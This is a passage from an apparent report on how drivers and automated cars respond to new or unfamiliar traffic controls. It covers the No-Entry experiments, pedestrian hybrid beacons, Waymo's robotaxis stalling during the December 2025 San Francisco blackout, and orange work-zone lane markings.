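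The instructions probably explain much of the disagreement. Martens had told her viewers to look for a change, so they were already examining the signs, and an odd one stood out. Drivers following a road have no such instruction. An odd sign can stand out to them only if they look where it is, and they are less likely to look in an unlikely place. If this is right, the video study underestimates how many people would miss a changed sign in ordinary driving, and its ranking of changes applies only after a driver has begun to examine the sign.

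### Martens's three levels of performance

The three levels that Martens takes from Rasmussen also differ in what controls the driver's attention. Control is top-down when drivers look for something because they expect or need it, and bottom-up when something in view attracts their attention or directly triggers a response. Martens's model also includes practice, arousal, mental load and the time a task takes.

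| Level | Example | Control | Predicted cause of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based | Driving in a city centre for the first time | Mostly bottom-up | The driver has too much to process and does not select the right information in time |
| Rule-based | Giving priority | Strongly top-down | Expectations keep out information that does not fit them |
| Skill-based | Keeping in lane | Entirely bottom-up | The response is automatic, with no top-down control to correct it |

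van der Horst (2009), in *Waarnemen, aandacht en afleiding*, a course text on perception and distraction, adds two ways in which rule-based driving can go wrong. A driver may select the wrong rule and apply it anyway, and a routine that she has already started can be hard to interrupt. Someone who has begun her usual turn into a road may therefore continue even though the sign at its entrance is new.

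Martens blames the misses in the No-Entry experiment on a wrong expectation, which belongs to the rule-based level of the model. This explanation fits the model if the level depends on how well the driver has practised the task, rather than on whether she knows the road. Van der Horst's examples support this reading, since he classes a beginner who still has to think about changing gear as knowledge-based. An experienced driver who turns into an unfamiliar but ordinary-looking road is applying a rule she has used for years. If the level depended on the road instead, she would be driving at the knowledge-based level, and one might expect overload to cause the miss.

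That makes the model more plausible but harder to test. If researchers can assign a miss to either level afterwards, almost any result will fit the model. They would need to establish the level independently, for instance by measuring mental load as the driver approaches the sign. Drivers who miss the sign because of overload should be working hard at that moment, whereas those who miss it because of a wrong expectation should be fairly relaxed.

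Adding signs in the No-Entry experiment reduced the number of errors. This indirectly supports Martens's explanation that drivers are relaxed and have the wrong expectation. An extra sign would give such drivers a reason to look again, but it might well make matters worse if they were overloaded, because they would have more to read. The evidence is not decisive, since a prominent sign could also help an overloaded driver pick out what matters.

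The stop-sign experiment broadly fits the rule-based level, since learned expectations controlled the drivers' search. But in the model, expectations mainly keep out information that doesn't fit, while the difference between intersections and mid-block locations suggests that drivers often did not look in the right place. An agency would need to know which had happened, because moving a sign to where drivers search would help those who never looked, but those who looked and took nothing in need a different sign or a warning.

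Overload and expectation may also be less separate than they appear in the table. Hannon describes a study by White and Davies in which people's expectations became more specific as the visual load increased, so people were less likely to detect anything unexpected. A visitor in a busy city centre could then miss a No-Entry sign both because there is too much to look at and because they don't expect the sign.

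None of these three experiments tests the skill-based level. The New Zealand drivers quickly noticed a missing centre line, which fits the idea that lane keeping depends directly on what a driver sees. The model would predict a failure such as steering along an old line that no longer applies, because the line is still visible.

### Yellow signs and spoken messages

In the No-Entry experiment, Martens also compared ways of warning drivers. Fewer drivers entered the road when an additional yellow sign announced that the traffic situation had changed, but some still did. None entered when a voice in the car warned them.

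The voice probably helps because a driver does not have to be looking for it. A yellow sign is easier to see than an ordinary one, but drivers still have to look at it, and the drivers who need it most have stopped examining signs. The sound message in the video study helped viewers in much the same way, by raising their attention before they reached the changed sign.

*The failure to respond to changes in the road environment*, the journal article on the No-Entry experiment, reports that a general warning from the signs or the voice was sufficient, without specifying what had changed. Hannon's review similarly reports that telling people to watch for changes in unexpected places improved their performance, while teaching them which changes to look for and having them practise gave mixed results.

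This suggests that the standard American sign for a new traffic pattern may help, since it does not specify the change either. A general warning presumably works by making a driver stop relying on what she expects and read the next sign carefully, so it can help only if that sign is clear. A visitor might also get less from a warning that something has changed, because she does not know what was there before.

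An advance warning also helps because even people who respond to something unexpected tend to do so late. In Martens's laboratory experiments with a predictable sequence of shapes, responses to unexpected targets were much slower than the average response (t(4) = 4.15, p < 0.014). The four degrees of freedom imply only about five people, so the size of the delay is uncertain. According to van der Horst, such delays occur because people need to look at unexpected information more times, and for longer each time. A warning placed well ahead of the change gives drivers time for those looks.

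The perfect score for the voice message supports a strong effect, but it does not guarantee that no driver will ever ignore the message. If each driver has a chance p of entering the road despite the message, the chance that none of n drivers enters is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit for p of roughly 3/n. With 20 drivers, for example, a perfect score would still be compatible with a true error rate of about 14%.

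In *Rijsimulatoronderzoek naar het gedrag van mensen in het verkeer*, van der Horst (2008) distinguishes a simulator's relative validity, where measures rank in the same order as on the road, from its absolute validity, where the effects are also the same size. Relative validity is enough to conclude that a voice works better than a yellow sign, but predicting how many drivers will enter a real No-Entry road requires absolute validity. Validity also has to be established separately for each research question. In one comparison, the simulator at TNO, the Dutch institute where Martens worked, reproduced how drivers behave on narrow motorway lanes very well, but this is weak evidence that they read signs in the simulator as they would on the road.

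Participants probably heard the warning voice at most a few times. In a real car it would compete with navigation instructions and other alerts, and drivers may learn to ignore it if many of its warnings are unimportant. Hannon found that alerts helped novice users most and adding a speech interface made performance worse in some studies. Drivers may also see little need for such a system. Experiments by Levin and colleagues, which Hannon reviews, found that most people find it hard to believe they could miss an obvious change.

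Stricter enforcement would do little for drivers who do not realise they are breaking a rule. Van der Horst recommends enforcement mainly for people who knowingly drive unsafely, and roads that match drivers' expectations for everyone else. He advises designers to ask, for each sign, whether drivers will expect that kind of information at that place and time. For a new No-Entry road, this could mean rebuilding the entrance so that it no longer looks like a way in. That costs more than a sign, but it would help both visitors and regular drivers, including those whose cars do not give spoken warnings. A spoken warning can cover a new rule only if the car has received it.

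## A signal most drivers had never seen: the pedestrian hybrid beacon

A warning can get drivers to look at a new sign or signal, but they may still not know what it requires them to do. The pedestrian hybrid beacon, an American crossing signal, makes it unusually easy to distinguish failing to notice a signal from failing to understand it, because many of the drivers who respond to it wrongly have already stopped in front of it.

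Richard Nassi developed the beacon in Tucson, Arizona, in the late 1990s, according to TRB's *Safety Effectiveness of the HAWK or Pedestrian Hybrid Beacon*. He called it the HAWK, for High-intensity Activated crossWalK, and designed it to help people cross wide main roads at junctions with small side streets. At a school crossing on a state highway, a car passing a line of stopped cars knocked down a child. The child was unhurt, but the parents and a state senator wanted a footbridge immediately, according to the Arizona transportation department (ADOT, 2019). The city and the department soon installed one of the early HAWKs there.

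Tucson had more than 60 of these signals by the time FHWA used its approval procedure for new devices to add them to the 2009 MUTCD as pedestrian hybrid beacons. Drivers elsewhere then began to encounter a signal they had never been taught about.

### The five phases

The beacon has two red lamps side by side above a single yellow one. It stays dark until a pedestrian presses a button, then runs through four lit phases and goes dark again. The durations below come from 20 beacons in Tucson and Austin, Texas.

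| Drivers see | Drivers must | Pedestrians see | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No light | Proceed with caution | Wait | Until someone presses the button |
| Flashing yellow | Slow down | Wait | 3–4 seconds |
| Steady yellow | Prepare to stop | Wait | 3–4 seconds |
| Two steady reds | Stop and stay stopped | Walk | 8–12 seconds |
| Two reds flashing alternately | Stop, then proceed if the crosswalk is clear | Raised hand and countdown | 15–29 seconds |

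Drivers know the yellow phases and the steady red from ordinary traffic lights. The dark and alternating red phases are harder because each resembles something with a different meaning. A dark traffic light usually has no power. Alternating red lights appear on school buses and at railway crossings, where, as Jalopnik's *These Pedestrian Traffic Signals Are Confusing Drivers* points out, drivers have to stay stopped.

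The flashing red phase is meant to save drivers time. They may go once the pedestrian has cleared their side of the road, whereas at an ordinary signal they must wait for the whole red phase even if the pedestrian crossed quickly. But every driver in the queue must first come to a full stop at the line, even one who has already been standing still for half a minute a few car lengths back.

### Stopping for the beacon and misreading it

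The Federal Highway Administration's *Road User Behaviors At Pedestrian Hybrid Beacons* (2016) describes what drivers did at the 20 beacons in Tucson and Austin. Researchers filmed 78 hours of dry daytime traffic, in which pedestrians activated the beacons 1,149 times. Of the 3,504 drivers who should have yielded to a pedestrian, 3,359 (96%) did. The lowest rate at any site was 87%.

Drivers did worse during the flashing red phase. When a queue was waiting, at least one driver entered the crosswalk without stopping completely in about half of the activations. The share of drivers who did this could be much lower. For example, if each queue had five drivers who acted independently, and each had a 13% chance of not stopping completely, about half of the activations would include at least one such driver (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.5).

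Researchers in Massachusetts counted individual drivers and got much worse figures. Angelina Caggiano, Michael Knodler and their co-authors observed ten of the state's 40 beacons, and Axios' *Drivers can't figure out new pedestrian crosswalks* covered the study in October 2025. Nearly a quarter of drivers went through the steady red, and 65% went through the flashing red, according to UMass Amherst, the researchers' university. Caggiano says many of the 65% had been waiting in the queue and then rolled forward.

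The two studies conflict less than they seem to. FHWA's researchers counted a failure to yield only if a pedestrian was crossing on the driver's side or clearly about to, while the Massachusetts figure for flashing red includes drivers who rolled over an empty crosswalk. Tucson drivers had also had these beacons for well over a decade, and the city had run public campaigns and stepped up enforcement. It is harder to explain why a quarter of Massachusetts drivers went through the steady red, which means the same on these beacons as at any traffic light.

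Caggiano suggests a cause that has little to do with unfamiliarity. Some drivers stop as soon as they see somebody waiting, while the beacon is still dark or yellow, and the pedestrian finishes crossing before the lights turn red. Drivers who arrive later see a red light and an empty crosswalk, and some apparently conclude that they can go. Early stops were most common where walking and cycling trails cross the road. There, 19% of drivers stopped at a dark beacon and 32% at a flashing yellow, compared with 9% and 19% across all ten sites.

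A driver who rolls forward from a queue must have noticed the beacon, since she stopped for it, unlike the drivers who crossed a new yield line without reacting. She may have misinterpreted the signal, or she may have understood it and been impatient. Many drivers roll through stop signs they understand, and we can't tell from a video of a car that doesn't quite stop which explanation is correct.

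Drivers may roll through the flashing red because they take the change from steady to flashing as permission to go, and miss the requirement to stop first. The beacon's resemblance to the signals on school buses and at railway crossings doesn't explain the rolling, because a driver who treated the beacon like one of those would wait until the lights went out. Most drivers who made errors went too soon instead. FHWA's researchers saw at least one driver wait until the lights went out in about 5% of activations, and many of those drivers had a pedestrian or a turning car in their way.

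The signs beside the beacon may encourage that reading. Austin's signs told drivers to stop on flashing red and then proceed if clear. For agencies that don't use the standard sign, FHWA later recommended one reading "STOP ON RED PROCEED ON FLASHING RED WHEN CLEAR". This wording is shorter, but a driver could obey it without stopping again on flashing red. Minnesota Transportation Research's *User Understanding of Pedestrian Hybrid Beacon Operation* (2025) notes that such signs vary widely in size and content and that drivers understand the alternating red particularly poorly. It announced a study of what drivers think each phase and sign means, which video alone cannot establish.

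Drivers do seem to learn what the beacon means. On two-lane city streets in Massachusetts, 11% failed to stop at the steady red, compared with 29% on four-lane roads. Most of the beacons on the two-lane streets are in Somerville and Cambridge, where Caggiano says drivers and pedestrians generally seem to know the device better. But it is also usually easier to stop on a narrow, slow street, however well drivers know the beacon.

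### How crashes fell anyway

The Federal Highway Administration's *Safety Effectiveness of the HAWK Pedestrian Crossing Treatment* (2010) compares crashes before and after Tucson installed beacons at 21 sites. Pedestrian crashes fell by 69% and all crashes by 29%.

A plain before-and-after count would mislead, because cities tend to put beacons where there have recently been many crashes. Some of those crashes were bad luck, and the number would probably have fallen without any beacon. The researchers therefore used an empirical Bayes method, which estimates how many crashes to expect at a site by mixing two numbers:

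expected crashes = w × (typical number at similar junctions) + (1 − w) × (number counted at this site before).

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. If similar junctions typically have two crashes in a period, this one had six, and w is one half, the expected number is four. If two crashes happen after the beacon goes in, the estimated reduction is 50%, although the raw count fell by 67%. The researchers also adjusted the expected number for changes in traffic and the length of each period.

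The estimated reduction in pedestrian crashes depends on the method of calculation. The FHWA study used two ways of deciding which crashes belonged to a junction and three versions of the comparison with other junctions. The six results range from 51% to 69%, and the headline figure is the highest. Only the three results that counted every crash recorded under the junction's street names were statistically significant. FHWA had a reason to prefer this broad count for pedestrians, since the beacon may draw people from farther along the street, but the other two results based on it were 57% and 59%.

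These percentages are based on few crashes. The published rates imply roughly 27 pedestrian crashes at the 21 sites in the three years before installation and four or five crashes in the period after. A fall that large is unlikely to be due to chance, though its exact size is uncertain. The 15% reduction in severe crashes was not statistically significant. A later study of 52 beacons, which the U.S. Department of Transportation summarises, is probably a better guide to what another city should expect. It found that pedestrian-related crashes fell by 46% and all crashes by 18%.

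Neither number covers the first two months after each installation, which the Tucson researchers left out as a learning period. This makes sense for estimating the long-term effect, but it removes the months when drivers knew the beacon least and misunderstanding would do most harm. The length of the learning period was also an assumption. Drivers presumably learn from encountering a beacon rather than from time passing, and in a state with only 40 beacons, many drivers may go a year without meeting one.

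Crashes can fall even if many drivers misread one of the beacon's phases, because some phases are more dangerous than others. Pedestrians step out during the steady red, which most drivers obey. By the time the red lights flash, many pedestrians have cleared the nearer lanes, and a driver who rolls slowly over an empty crosswalk breaks the law without endangering anyone. The beacon also comes with a ladder-pattern crosswalk, a stop line about 50 feet back and several signs, which help drivers who are unsure what the lights mean.

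A beacon that many drivers disobey can still reduce the number who ignore pedestrians. If 60% of drivers ignored pedestrians at a crossing before it had a beacon (an invented figure), and 24% now drive through the steady red, as in Massachusetts, pedestrians face 60% fewer such drivers. Some of the remaining danger is unrelated to how drivers read the beacon. In Tucson and Austin, slightly under half of the 54 filmed conflicts happened while the beacon was unlit, usually because a pedestrian had not pressed the button or had not waited.

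Misreading the flashing red seems most likely to injure someone at a trail crossing, where a cyclist or runner may speed up to cross before the countdown ends, just as the waiting vehicles start to move. Knodler and Caggiano recommend that agencies carefully consider whether the beacon is the right device for these crossings.

### When dark means go and when it means stop

At an ordinary junction, drivers must treat a signal that has lost power as a stop sign. A hybrid beacon is dark most of the time, and drivers are supposed to continue when it is dark. The City of Lincoln's *Pedestrian Hybrid Beacon* gives the instruction as "Proceed With Caution". Traffic engineers worried that drivers would treat a dark beacon as a stop sign too and stop unnecessarily, with other cars close behind.

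The film from Tucson and Austin suggests that drivers rarely stop at a dark beacon out of confusion. FHWA's researchers checked every vehicle that stopped at one and found that each had stopped for traffic ahead, a loading bus or truck, or a pedestrian. Caggiano thinks the 9% of drivers who stopped at dark beacons in Massachusetts were mostly letting somebody cross.

Drivers have several clues that a dark beacon is working normally. Its lamps form a triangle, the sign beside it reads CROSSWALK, and the shops across the road have their lights on. The shape may matter, since Tucson's earliest beacons looked more like a standard vertical signal. In a power cut, however, a beacon without a backup supply looks the same as it does at rest. If a pedestrian presses the button, the red light doesn't come on, and approaching drivers can't tell from the beacon itself that it has failed.

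The two possible mistakes also have different consequences. Stopping at a resting beacon wastes a few seconds and risks a rear-end collision, while driving through a failed signal at a busy junction could put a car in front of cross traffic. A driver who cannot tell which she is looking at is safer slowing down and preparing to stop. Waymo's automated cars followed a version of this policy in San Francisco, with an extra step.

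### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks remote assistance to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. The cars handled more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but the requests for confirmation piled up.

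Waymo gave California's utilities regulator a timeline in a filing (Waymo, 2026). The first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the requests began to rise far above their usual volume, and answers slowed. Waymo attributes the surge to the scale of the outage and the cars' caution, but it also came around sunset, and unlit signals are harder to see after dark. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

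Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, some because of congestion or other ordinary causes. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, which mistakes the number of stops for the number of cars. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times.

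Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, as The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March 2026. Simple arithmetic shows how quickly such a team can fall behind. Suppose that all 70 were working and each request took two minutes. They could answer 35 a minute, so with 30 requests a minute there would be little delay. With 40 a minute, the backlog would grow by five every minute. After half an hour 150 cars would be waiting, and a new request would take more than four minutes to reach an assistant. Each waiting car also blocks others, which can set off further requests. (The request rates and the two minutes are invented.)

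Remote assistance normally works because cars get stuck at different times for unrelated reasons. In a blackout, hundreds of cars need help with the same problem at once. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks early on, when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked during smaller outages, so the company had little warning from experience that they would fail.

The city had to deal with the stopped cars. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others obstructed fire crews, including the first crew at the substation, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent most of the two and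 a half hours on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, because cars already stuck in the street still needed help.

SFMTA acknowledges that its records cannot cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. The records do show that during an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called the same hotline five times without getting an effective response. It took a text from the mayor to get the problem dealt with.

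The cars had mostly detected the signals and had the right rule for them, but could not determine with confidence whether to apply it. A camera detects only unlit lamps, which could belong to a failed traffic light or a resting hybrid beacon. A prior map that records the type of device can distinguish the two, but it cannot show that the power is out across the city. Knowing about the outage would have made the repeated checks unnecessary.

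Waymo has since given its cars that information. Staff can mark a region as blacked out, and an internal alert goes off when requests about dead signals spike. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the city hearing that cars in a marked region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). In Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles*, Waymo attorney Allison Drutchas said the extra caution had become counterproductive and that a car should sometimes act on its own decision and go without waiting for an answer.

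This fixes the backlog but removes a check that Waymo once thought worthwhile. If the software misclassifies a junction in a marked region, no human will review the decision before the car moves. Skipping that review is probably still the better choice in a wide blackout, since a robotaxi parked in front of an ambulance is dangerous too. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, instead wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff for such emergencies. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the engineer Philip Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could also cut the mobile connections that remote assistance and blackout notices depend on.

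### Signs from another country

Many times a day, a driver abroad sees signs that every local driver understands but that are as unfamiliar to the visitor as the beacon was to most drivers. Research on this is patchy. Shang, Lu and colleagues (2021) review some of it in *Eye-Tracking Evaluation of Exit Advance Guide Signs in Highway Tunnels*, which also reports their own experiment on Chinese tunnel signs. They describe work by Stephanie Hurtado in three countries, in which people looked longer at unfamiliar road signs, and cross-cultural research in which people scored poorly on signs from elsewhere and misinterpreted the rules.

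Looking longer evidently did not help drivers understand the signs. The drivers who missed a changed yield sign had too little reason to examine it, but a visitor may study a sign carefully and still misunderstand it. In another experiment that Shang and colleagues cite, people easily understood and learned unfamiliar signs that followed ergonomic principles, such as using a symbol that physically matches the situation it refers to. Drivers also misunderstand signs from their own country. American drivers' comprehension of 85 symbols from the MUTCD ranged from 99% to below 40%, with about ten signs below 40%.

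Foreign signs that look familiar may mislead drivers more than wholly unfamiliar ones, which a visitor might look up. On German motorways, an orange arrow on a white background marks an optional route recommended for avoiding congestion. According to Авто24's *Оранжевая стрелка на автобане*, a Ukrainian motoring article, many Ukrainians take it for an ordinary detour sign, because in Ukraine a black arrow on yellow directs traffic around a closed road, and some therefore believe they have to follow it. The article gives no figures for how common the mistake is.

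### Signs that are not for drivers

Germany also has roadside panels that no driver needs to understand. Each is about 70 cm across and carries a black-and-white pattern of circles, triangles and squares. In December 2016 the motorway authority for southern Bavaria was installing 13 of them, about 2.5 km apart, on the A9 and A93 motorways around the Holledau interchange, according to Auto-Medienportal.Net's *A9* (2016).

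Automated test vehicles use the panels to calculate their position along and across the road. A car's camera recognises the pattern, and the software compares it with map data and other sensor readings, as Último Segundo's *Placa de trânsito rara existe apenas 13 vezes; veja função* (2026) explains. The panels belong to a test bed on about 140 km of the A9 between Nuremberg and Munich. The German government set it up with industry and the state of Bavaria in 2015, according to BASt's *Digital Motorway Test Bed*.

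The designers made the panels unlike any legal traffic sign so that nobody would mistake them for a rule. Politis, a Cypriot newspaper, reports that the pattern still puzzled some drivers, who feared that it might cost them money. The newspaper presents the panels as new, although they date from 2016. The unfamiliar shape stops a driver from confusing the panel with a sign she knows, but she still cannot tell that it isn't meant for her. Panels on posts beside a motorway are normally meant for drivers, so she can reasonably assume that this one is too. The mistake is harmless here, apart from the time she spends looking at the panel instead of the traffic.

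## Orange lane markings in work zones: a new marking tested on drivers and cameras

When a road crew moves a lane, the old line rarely disappears completely. The crew grinds off the paint, but flecks stay in the surface, or the freshly ground strip differs in colour from the worn pavement around it. Engineers call these traces ghost lines. InTrans' *Orange Work Zone Pavement Marking Midwest Field Test*, a summary of research in Wisconsin, notes that ghost lines can be quite conspicuous in certain light and from certain angles, even after the most effective removal.

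A driver in such a work zone may detect every line on the road and still follow the wrong one. The new lines can also be harder to see than the old ones. In *Orange Work Zone Pavement Markings*, DeDene and Dupont describe the winter of 2013–14 at Milwaukee's Zoo Interchange, the busiest freeway junction in Wisconsin, when salt and snow obscured the lane lines and made the lane shifts dangerous.

One remedy is to make temporary lines a different colour from permanent ones. The practice seems to have begun in Germany in the 1980s and is now routine in several European countries and in Ontario. In some places the temporary colour takes precedence over the old lines, so crews can leave the old lines in place. Elsewhere, crews also try to remove them. Auckland left the old lines and told drivers to follow the orange ones. *Effectiveness of Contrast Markings on Roadways and Orange Markings in Work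 Zones* (Williamson and Lin, 2023) reports that this saved money and avoided damaging the pavement, but that some drivers were unsure which lines to follow.

The yellow that Germany uses would be a poor choice in America, where yellow markings already have another meaning. Caltrans, California's transportation department, argued that orange would match the cones, drums and signs that drivers already associate with construction.

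### How a new marking gets into the MUTCD

The MUTCD prohibits any device it does not contain, so an American agency that wants to try orange lane markings needs the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) to agree to a test. FHWA's *Part 1 General* (2023) sets out the procedure.

1. **Request.** The agency that runs the road applies, because a paint manufacturer cannot. It describes the problem, states a hypothesis, compares the device with ones already allowed, and proposes control sites or explains why it needs none. It also certifies that no patent or trademark protects the device.
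2. **Approval.** FHWA reviews the request and may send questions back. It can ask for a laboratory or closed-course study first if an open road might be too dangerous.
3. **Evaluation.** The agency installs the device, measures its effects and reports to FHWA every six months. The experiment ends if the agency misses two reports in a row, and either side can stop it for safety reasons.
4. **Final report.** The agency has three months to report its results and to put the standard markings back, although FHWA sometimes lets a successful device stay.
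5. **Interim approval.** FHWA may allow agencies across the country to use the device before the manual changes. Each agency must still ask for written permission and keep a list of the places where it uses the device.
6. **Adoption.** FHWA publishes a proposed amendment, considers public comments and issues a final rule, which starts the two-year deadline for the states.

A device can skip the interim step, which FHWA reserves for devices with a substantial national benefit, where waiting for the next rulemaking would not be in the public interest. Separate local experiments do not ordinarily qualify without a research report on their overall findings. Foreign experience alone does not ordinarily qualify either, because laws, enforcement and driver licensing differ. Germany's experience with coloured lines over about forty years can therefore help an American agency design a test but cannot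 replace it.

A request does not have to cover a minimum number of sites, vehicles or crashes. FHWA can ask for more when it reviews an evaluation plan, but an agency usually has to fit its experiment around the construction it has planned.

The procedure can take a long time. From 2013 to 2023, ten states tested a small signal that tells people leaving their driveways when they may enter a one-lane work zone, according to ATSSA's *FHWA releases details on Residential Driveway Temporary Signal*. FHWA gave the signal interim approval in January 2025. FHWA can also withdraw an interim approval. It approved a typeface called Clearview for road signs in 2004, withdrew the approval in 2016 and reinstated it in 2018.

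### What drivers did in four states

The industry association ATSSA (2023) counted seven states that had tried orange markings by 2023. Wisconsin began at the Zoo Interchange, but traffic there was so complex, and the layout changed so often, that researchers could not isolate the effect of the colour. They then compared a matched pair of bridge projects on Interstate 94. Kentucky began its trial in 2019, and *Evaluation of Orange Pavement Striping for Use in Work Zones* (Lammers-Staats, Staats and Agent, 2021) reports the results. In 2022 Williamson and Lin studied two sites in Indiana. *Orange Contrasted Temporary Pavement Delineation in Construction Zones* (Linke, White and colleagues, 2023) evaluates the markings in a long work zone on Interstate 5 near San Diego.

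| State | Orange markings | Comparison | Average speed with orange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | Lines on a bridge project | A similar bridge project with white lines | 2 mph higher |
| Kentucky | Edge and lane lines in one work zone | A work zone with standard markings | No effect |
| Indiana | Tape at one site, paint at the other | The opposite direction at the painted site | 4 mph lower |
| California | Stripes ahead of white dashes or on both sides of them | The same road at other times | Slightly lower |

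The 2 mph difference in Wisconsin is based on 125 vehicles at one site and 93 at the other, and the researchers thought the shape of the two roads might explain it. In Kentucky, drivers averaged nearly 10 mph over the 55 mph limit, and Lammers-Staats and colleagues concluded that very few drivers slow down in a work zone, even with orange lines as a reminder.

Williamson and Lin used a radar gun to measure the speeds of 200 vehicles in each direction at Lebanon, Indiana, between 4 and 6 p.m. on a weekday. The speed limit was 55 mph, and vehicles averaged 62.7 mph with ordinary lines and 58.9 mph with orange ones. With 400 vehicles, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the orange lines were on the northbound side, around an exit with barrels and a barrier, and rush-hour traffic is often heavier in one direction. The conditions around the exit or heavier traffic could have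 slowed drivers regardless of the lines' colour.

The highest published speed was also shared by many vehicles on each side: twelve were doing exactly 70 mph on the side with ordinary lines, and nine were doing exactly 68 mph on the orange side. Traffic speeds normally thin out gradually towards the extremes, so someone may have selected or trimmed the sample. That possibility makes the 4 mph difference less trustworthy than its size suggests.

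### Keeping to the middle of the lane

Agencies want orange lines mainly to keep drivers in the correct lane, with slower traffic as a side benefit. A vehicle's position within its lane is therefore a more direct test of the markings than its speed.

In Wisconsin, almost 200,000 measurements of lane position showed no statistically significant effect, although drivers in the orange section traveled 4 to 6 inches farther to the right. If all those measurements were independent, even a one-inch difference would be significant, so the uncertainty probably comes from differences between the two roads, which recording more vehicles on them would not remove.

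Williamson and Lin conclude that orange lines help drivers keep to the centre. Three researchers watched video from each site and classed every vehicle as left, centre or right in its lane. In the left lane, 51% of drivers at Sellersburg and 41% at Lebanon kept to the centre, compared with 24% on a section with ordinary markings. In the right lane, fewer drivers kept to the centre at Sellersburg (49%) and Lebanon (32%) than on the ordinary section (59%).

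The barriers explain this mixture better than the paint does. At both orange sites, a concrete wall stood about two feet from the left edge line, so drivers in the left lane had good reason to move towards the middle. At Lebanon, drivers in the right lane moved left, away from the barrels at the exit. Williamson and Lin acknowledge that barriers may have influenced drivers.

Linke and colleagues, the California team, used the most elaborate method. They mounted cameras on bridges over the freeway and sprayed reference marks on the road so that software could convert a vehicle's position in the image into its distance from the centre of the lane. Ten minutes of video from one bridge covered 1,604 vehicles. Cameras that stay in place for months can record the same lanes with different markings, which removes the differences between roads that complicated the comparison in Wisconsin, although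 changes in the season, traffic and construction can still affect the results.

### Seventy-four per cent fewer crashes, at two sites

Williamson and Lin estimated a 74% reduction in lane-departure crashes in Indiana. They calculated how many crashes to expect, using a weighted method similar to the one used for Tucson's crossing beacons, then divided the actual number by the expected number. A ratio of 1 means no effect. The ratio was 0.21 at Sellersburg, where they compared the two directions of the freeway, and 0.30 at Lebanon, where they compared the road before and after. The average is about 0.26, which corresponds to a 74% reduction.

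The two sections were only three quarters of a mile and half a mile long, and construction projects do not last long, so there were probably very few crashes to count. If each site had one crash, for example, the ratios would imply about 4.8 expected crashes at Sellersburg and 3.3 at Lebanon, or 8.1 together. But a road with two crashes in one period could have a true average anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2. The real reduction could then be anywhere from 11% to 97%, even before allowing for differences between the two directions. Williamson and Lin say that the method is meant for larger data sets and that further studies may give different results.

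In Kentucky, crashes rose by 20%, and sideswipes were the most common type. Lammers-Staats and colleagues found signs that the crashes were less severe, and fewer happened at night or in the wet. They considered a single work zone too small a sample to be conclusive. The Indiana result covers only lane-departure crashes, so it does not directly contradict Kentucky's. But sideswipes often happen because a driver drifts out of a lane, and clearer lines ought to prevent some of them.

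A trial would have to be much larger to establish whether orange markings reduce crashes. Researchers would need roughly 350 crashes with ordinary markings and 280 with orange to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true reduction of 20%, by the usual approximation for random counts. A few short work zones will not produce that many. Two sites are enough to show that nothing obviously dangerous happened and to suggest what a larger study should measure, but not to give an agency a reliable number for planning.

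Roads & Bridges' *Orange Road Striping Pilot in San Diego* (2026) lists a 74% reduction in lane-departure crashes among its main points. The article is about the California pilot, but the figure almost certainly comes from Indiana.

### Orange lines that were not always orange

The trials also differed in the markings they tested. The tape at Sellersburg faded from fluorescent orange to peach in nearly three months. It looked white at night from the start because its glass beads, which reflect headlight beams back to the driver, returned white light. Indiana used orange beads in the Lebanon trial, so the marking stayed orange at night.

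In Wisconsin, one type of orange paint looked yellow under sodium street lamps, so the state installed LED lighting for the rest of the project. A quarter of the drivers who answered a survey about the Zoo Interchange thought the orange lines were too dark and blended into the pavement.

Engineers measure the light that a marking returns in millicandelas per square metre per lux. Indiana requires at least 50 on roads with limits below 70 mph. The orange tape started at 960 and fell to 382 in two months. The orange paint started at 249 and fell to 98 after 77 days. In Kentucky, the first paint wore off within 100 days, but a thicker coat with better reflective beads still measured 209 after 160 days. Crash and speed figures for a whole project therefore combine weeks when the orange lines were bright with weeks when they were dull or missing.

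Orange markings add little on a straight bridge deck with clear white lines, but may help more where lanes shift across old markings. Surveyed drivers and field engineers in Wisconsin preferred orange for such shifts, and InTrans suggests reserving it for places that require difficult manoeuvres. If every work zone had orange lines from end to end, drivers might soon stop noticing them, as drivers in the New Zealand simulator did with new warning signs.

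Surveys were more favourable to orange than the measurements of behaviour. The 1,185 responses in California showed a clear preference for it. Kentucky's 233 respondents split almost evenly, with 51% preferring orange by day and 49% by night. In Indiana, 88% said they had noticed the orange lines, but Williamson and Lin misreport this in their conclusion as 88% approving of them. Judging from the percentages, about 41 people answered that question and five had not noticed the lines. All had volunteered at a rest area, and people who stop to answer questions about a road may be more attentive than those who drive past.

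People's preference for orange lines is also weak evidence that the lines change how they drive. The Dutch drivers valued speed limits but still missed the changed signs.

### Where orange stands in 2026

Orange lane markings were still experimental in the summer of 2026. In June, the driveway signal was the only device on FHWA's list with an interim approval in force, and by July FHWA had not announced one for orange markings in its *MUTCD News Feed*.

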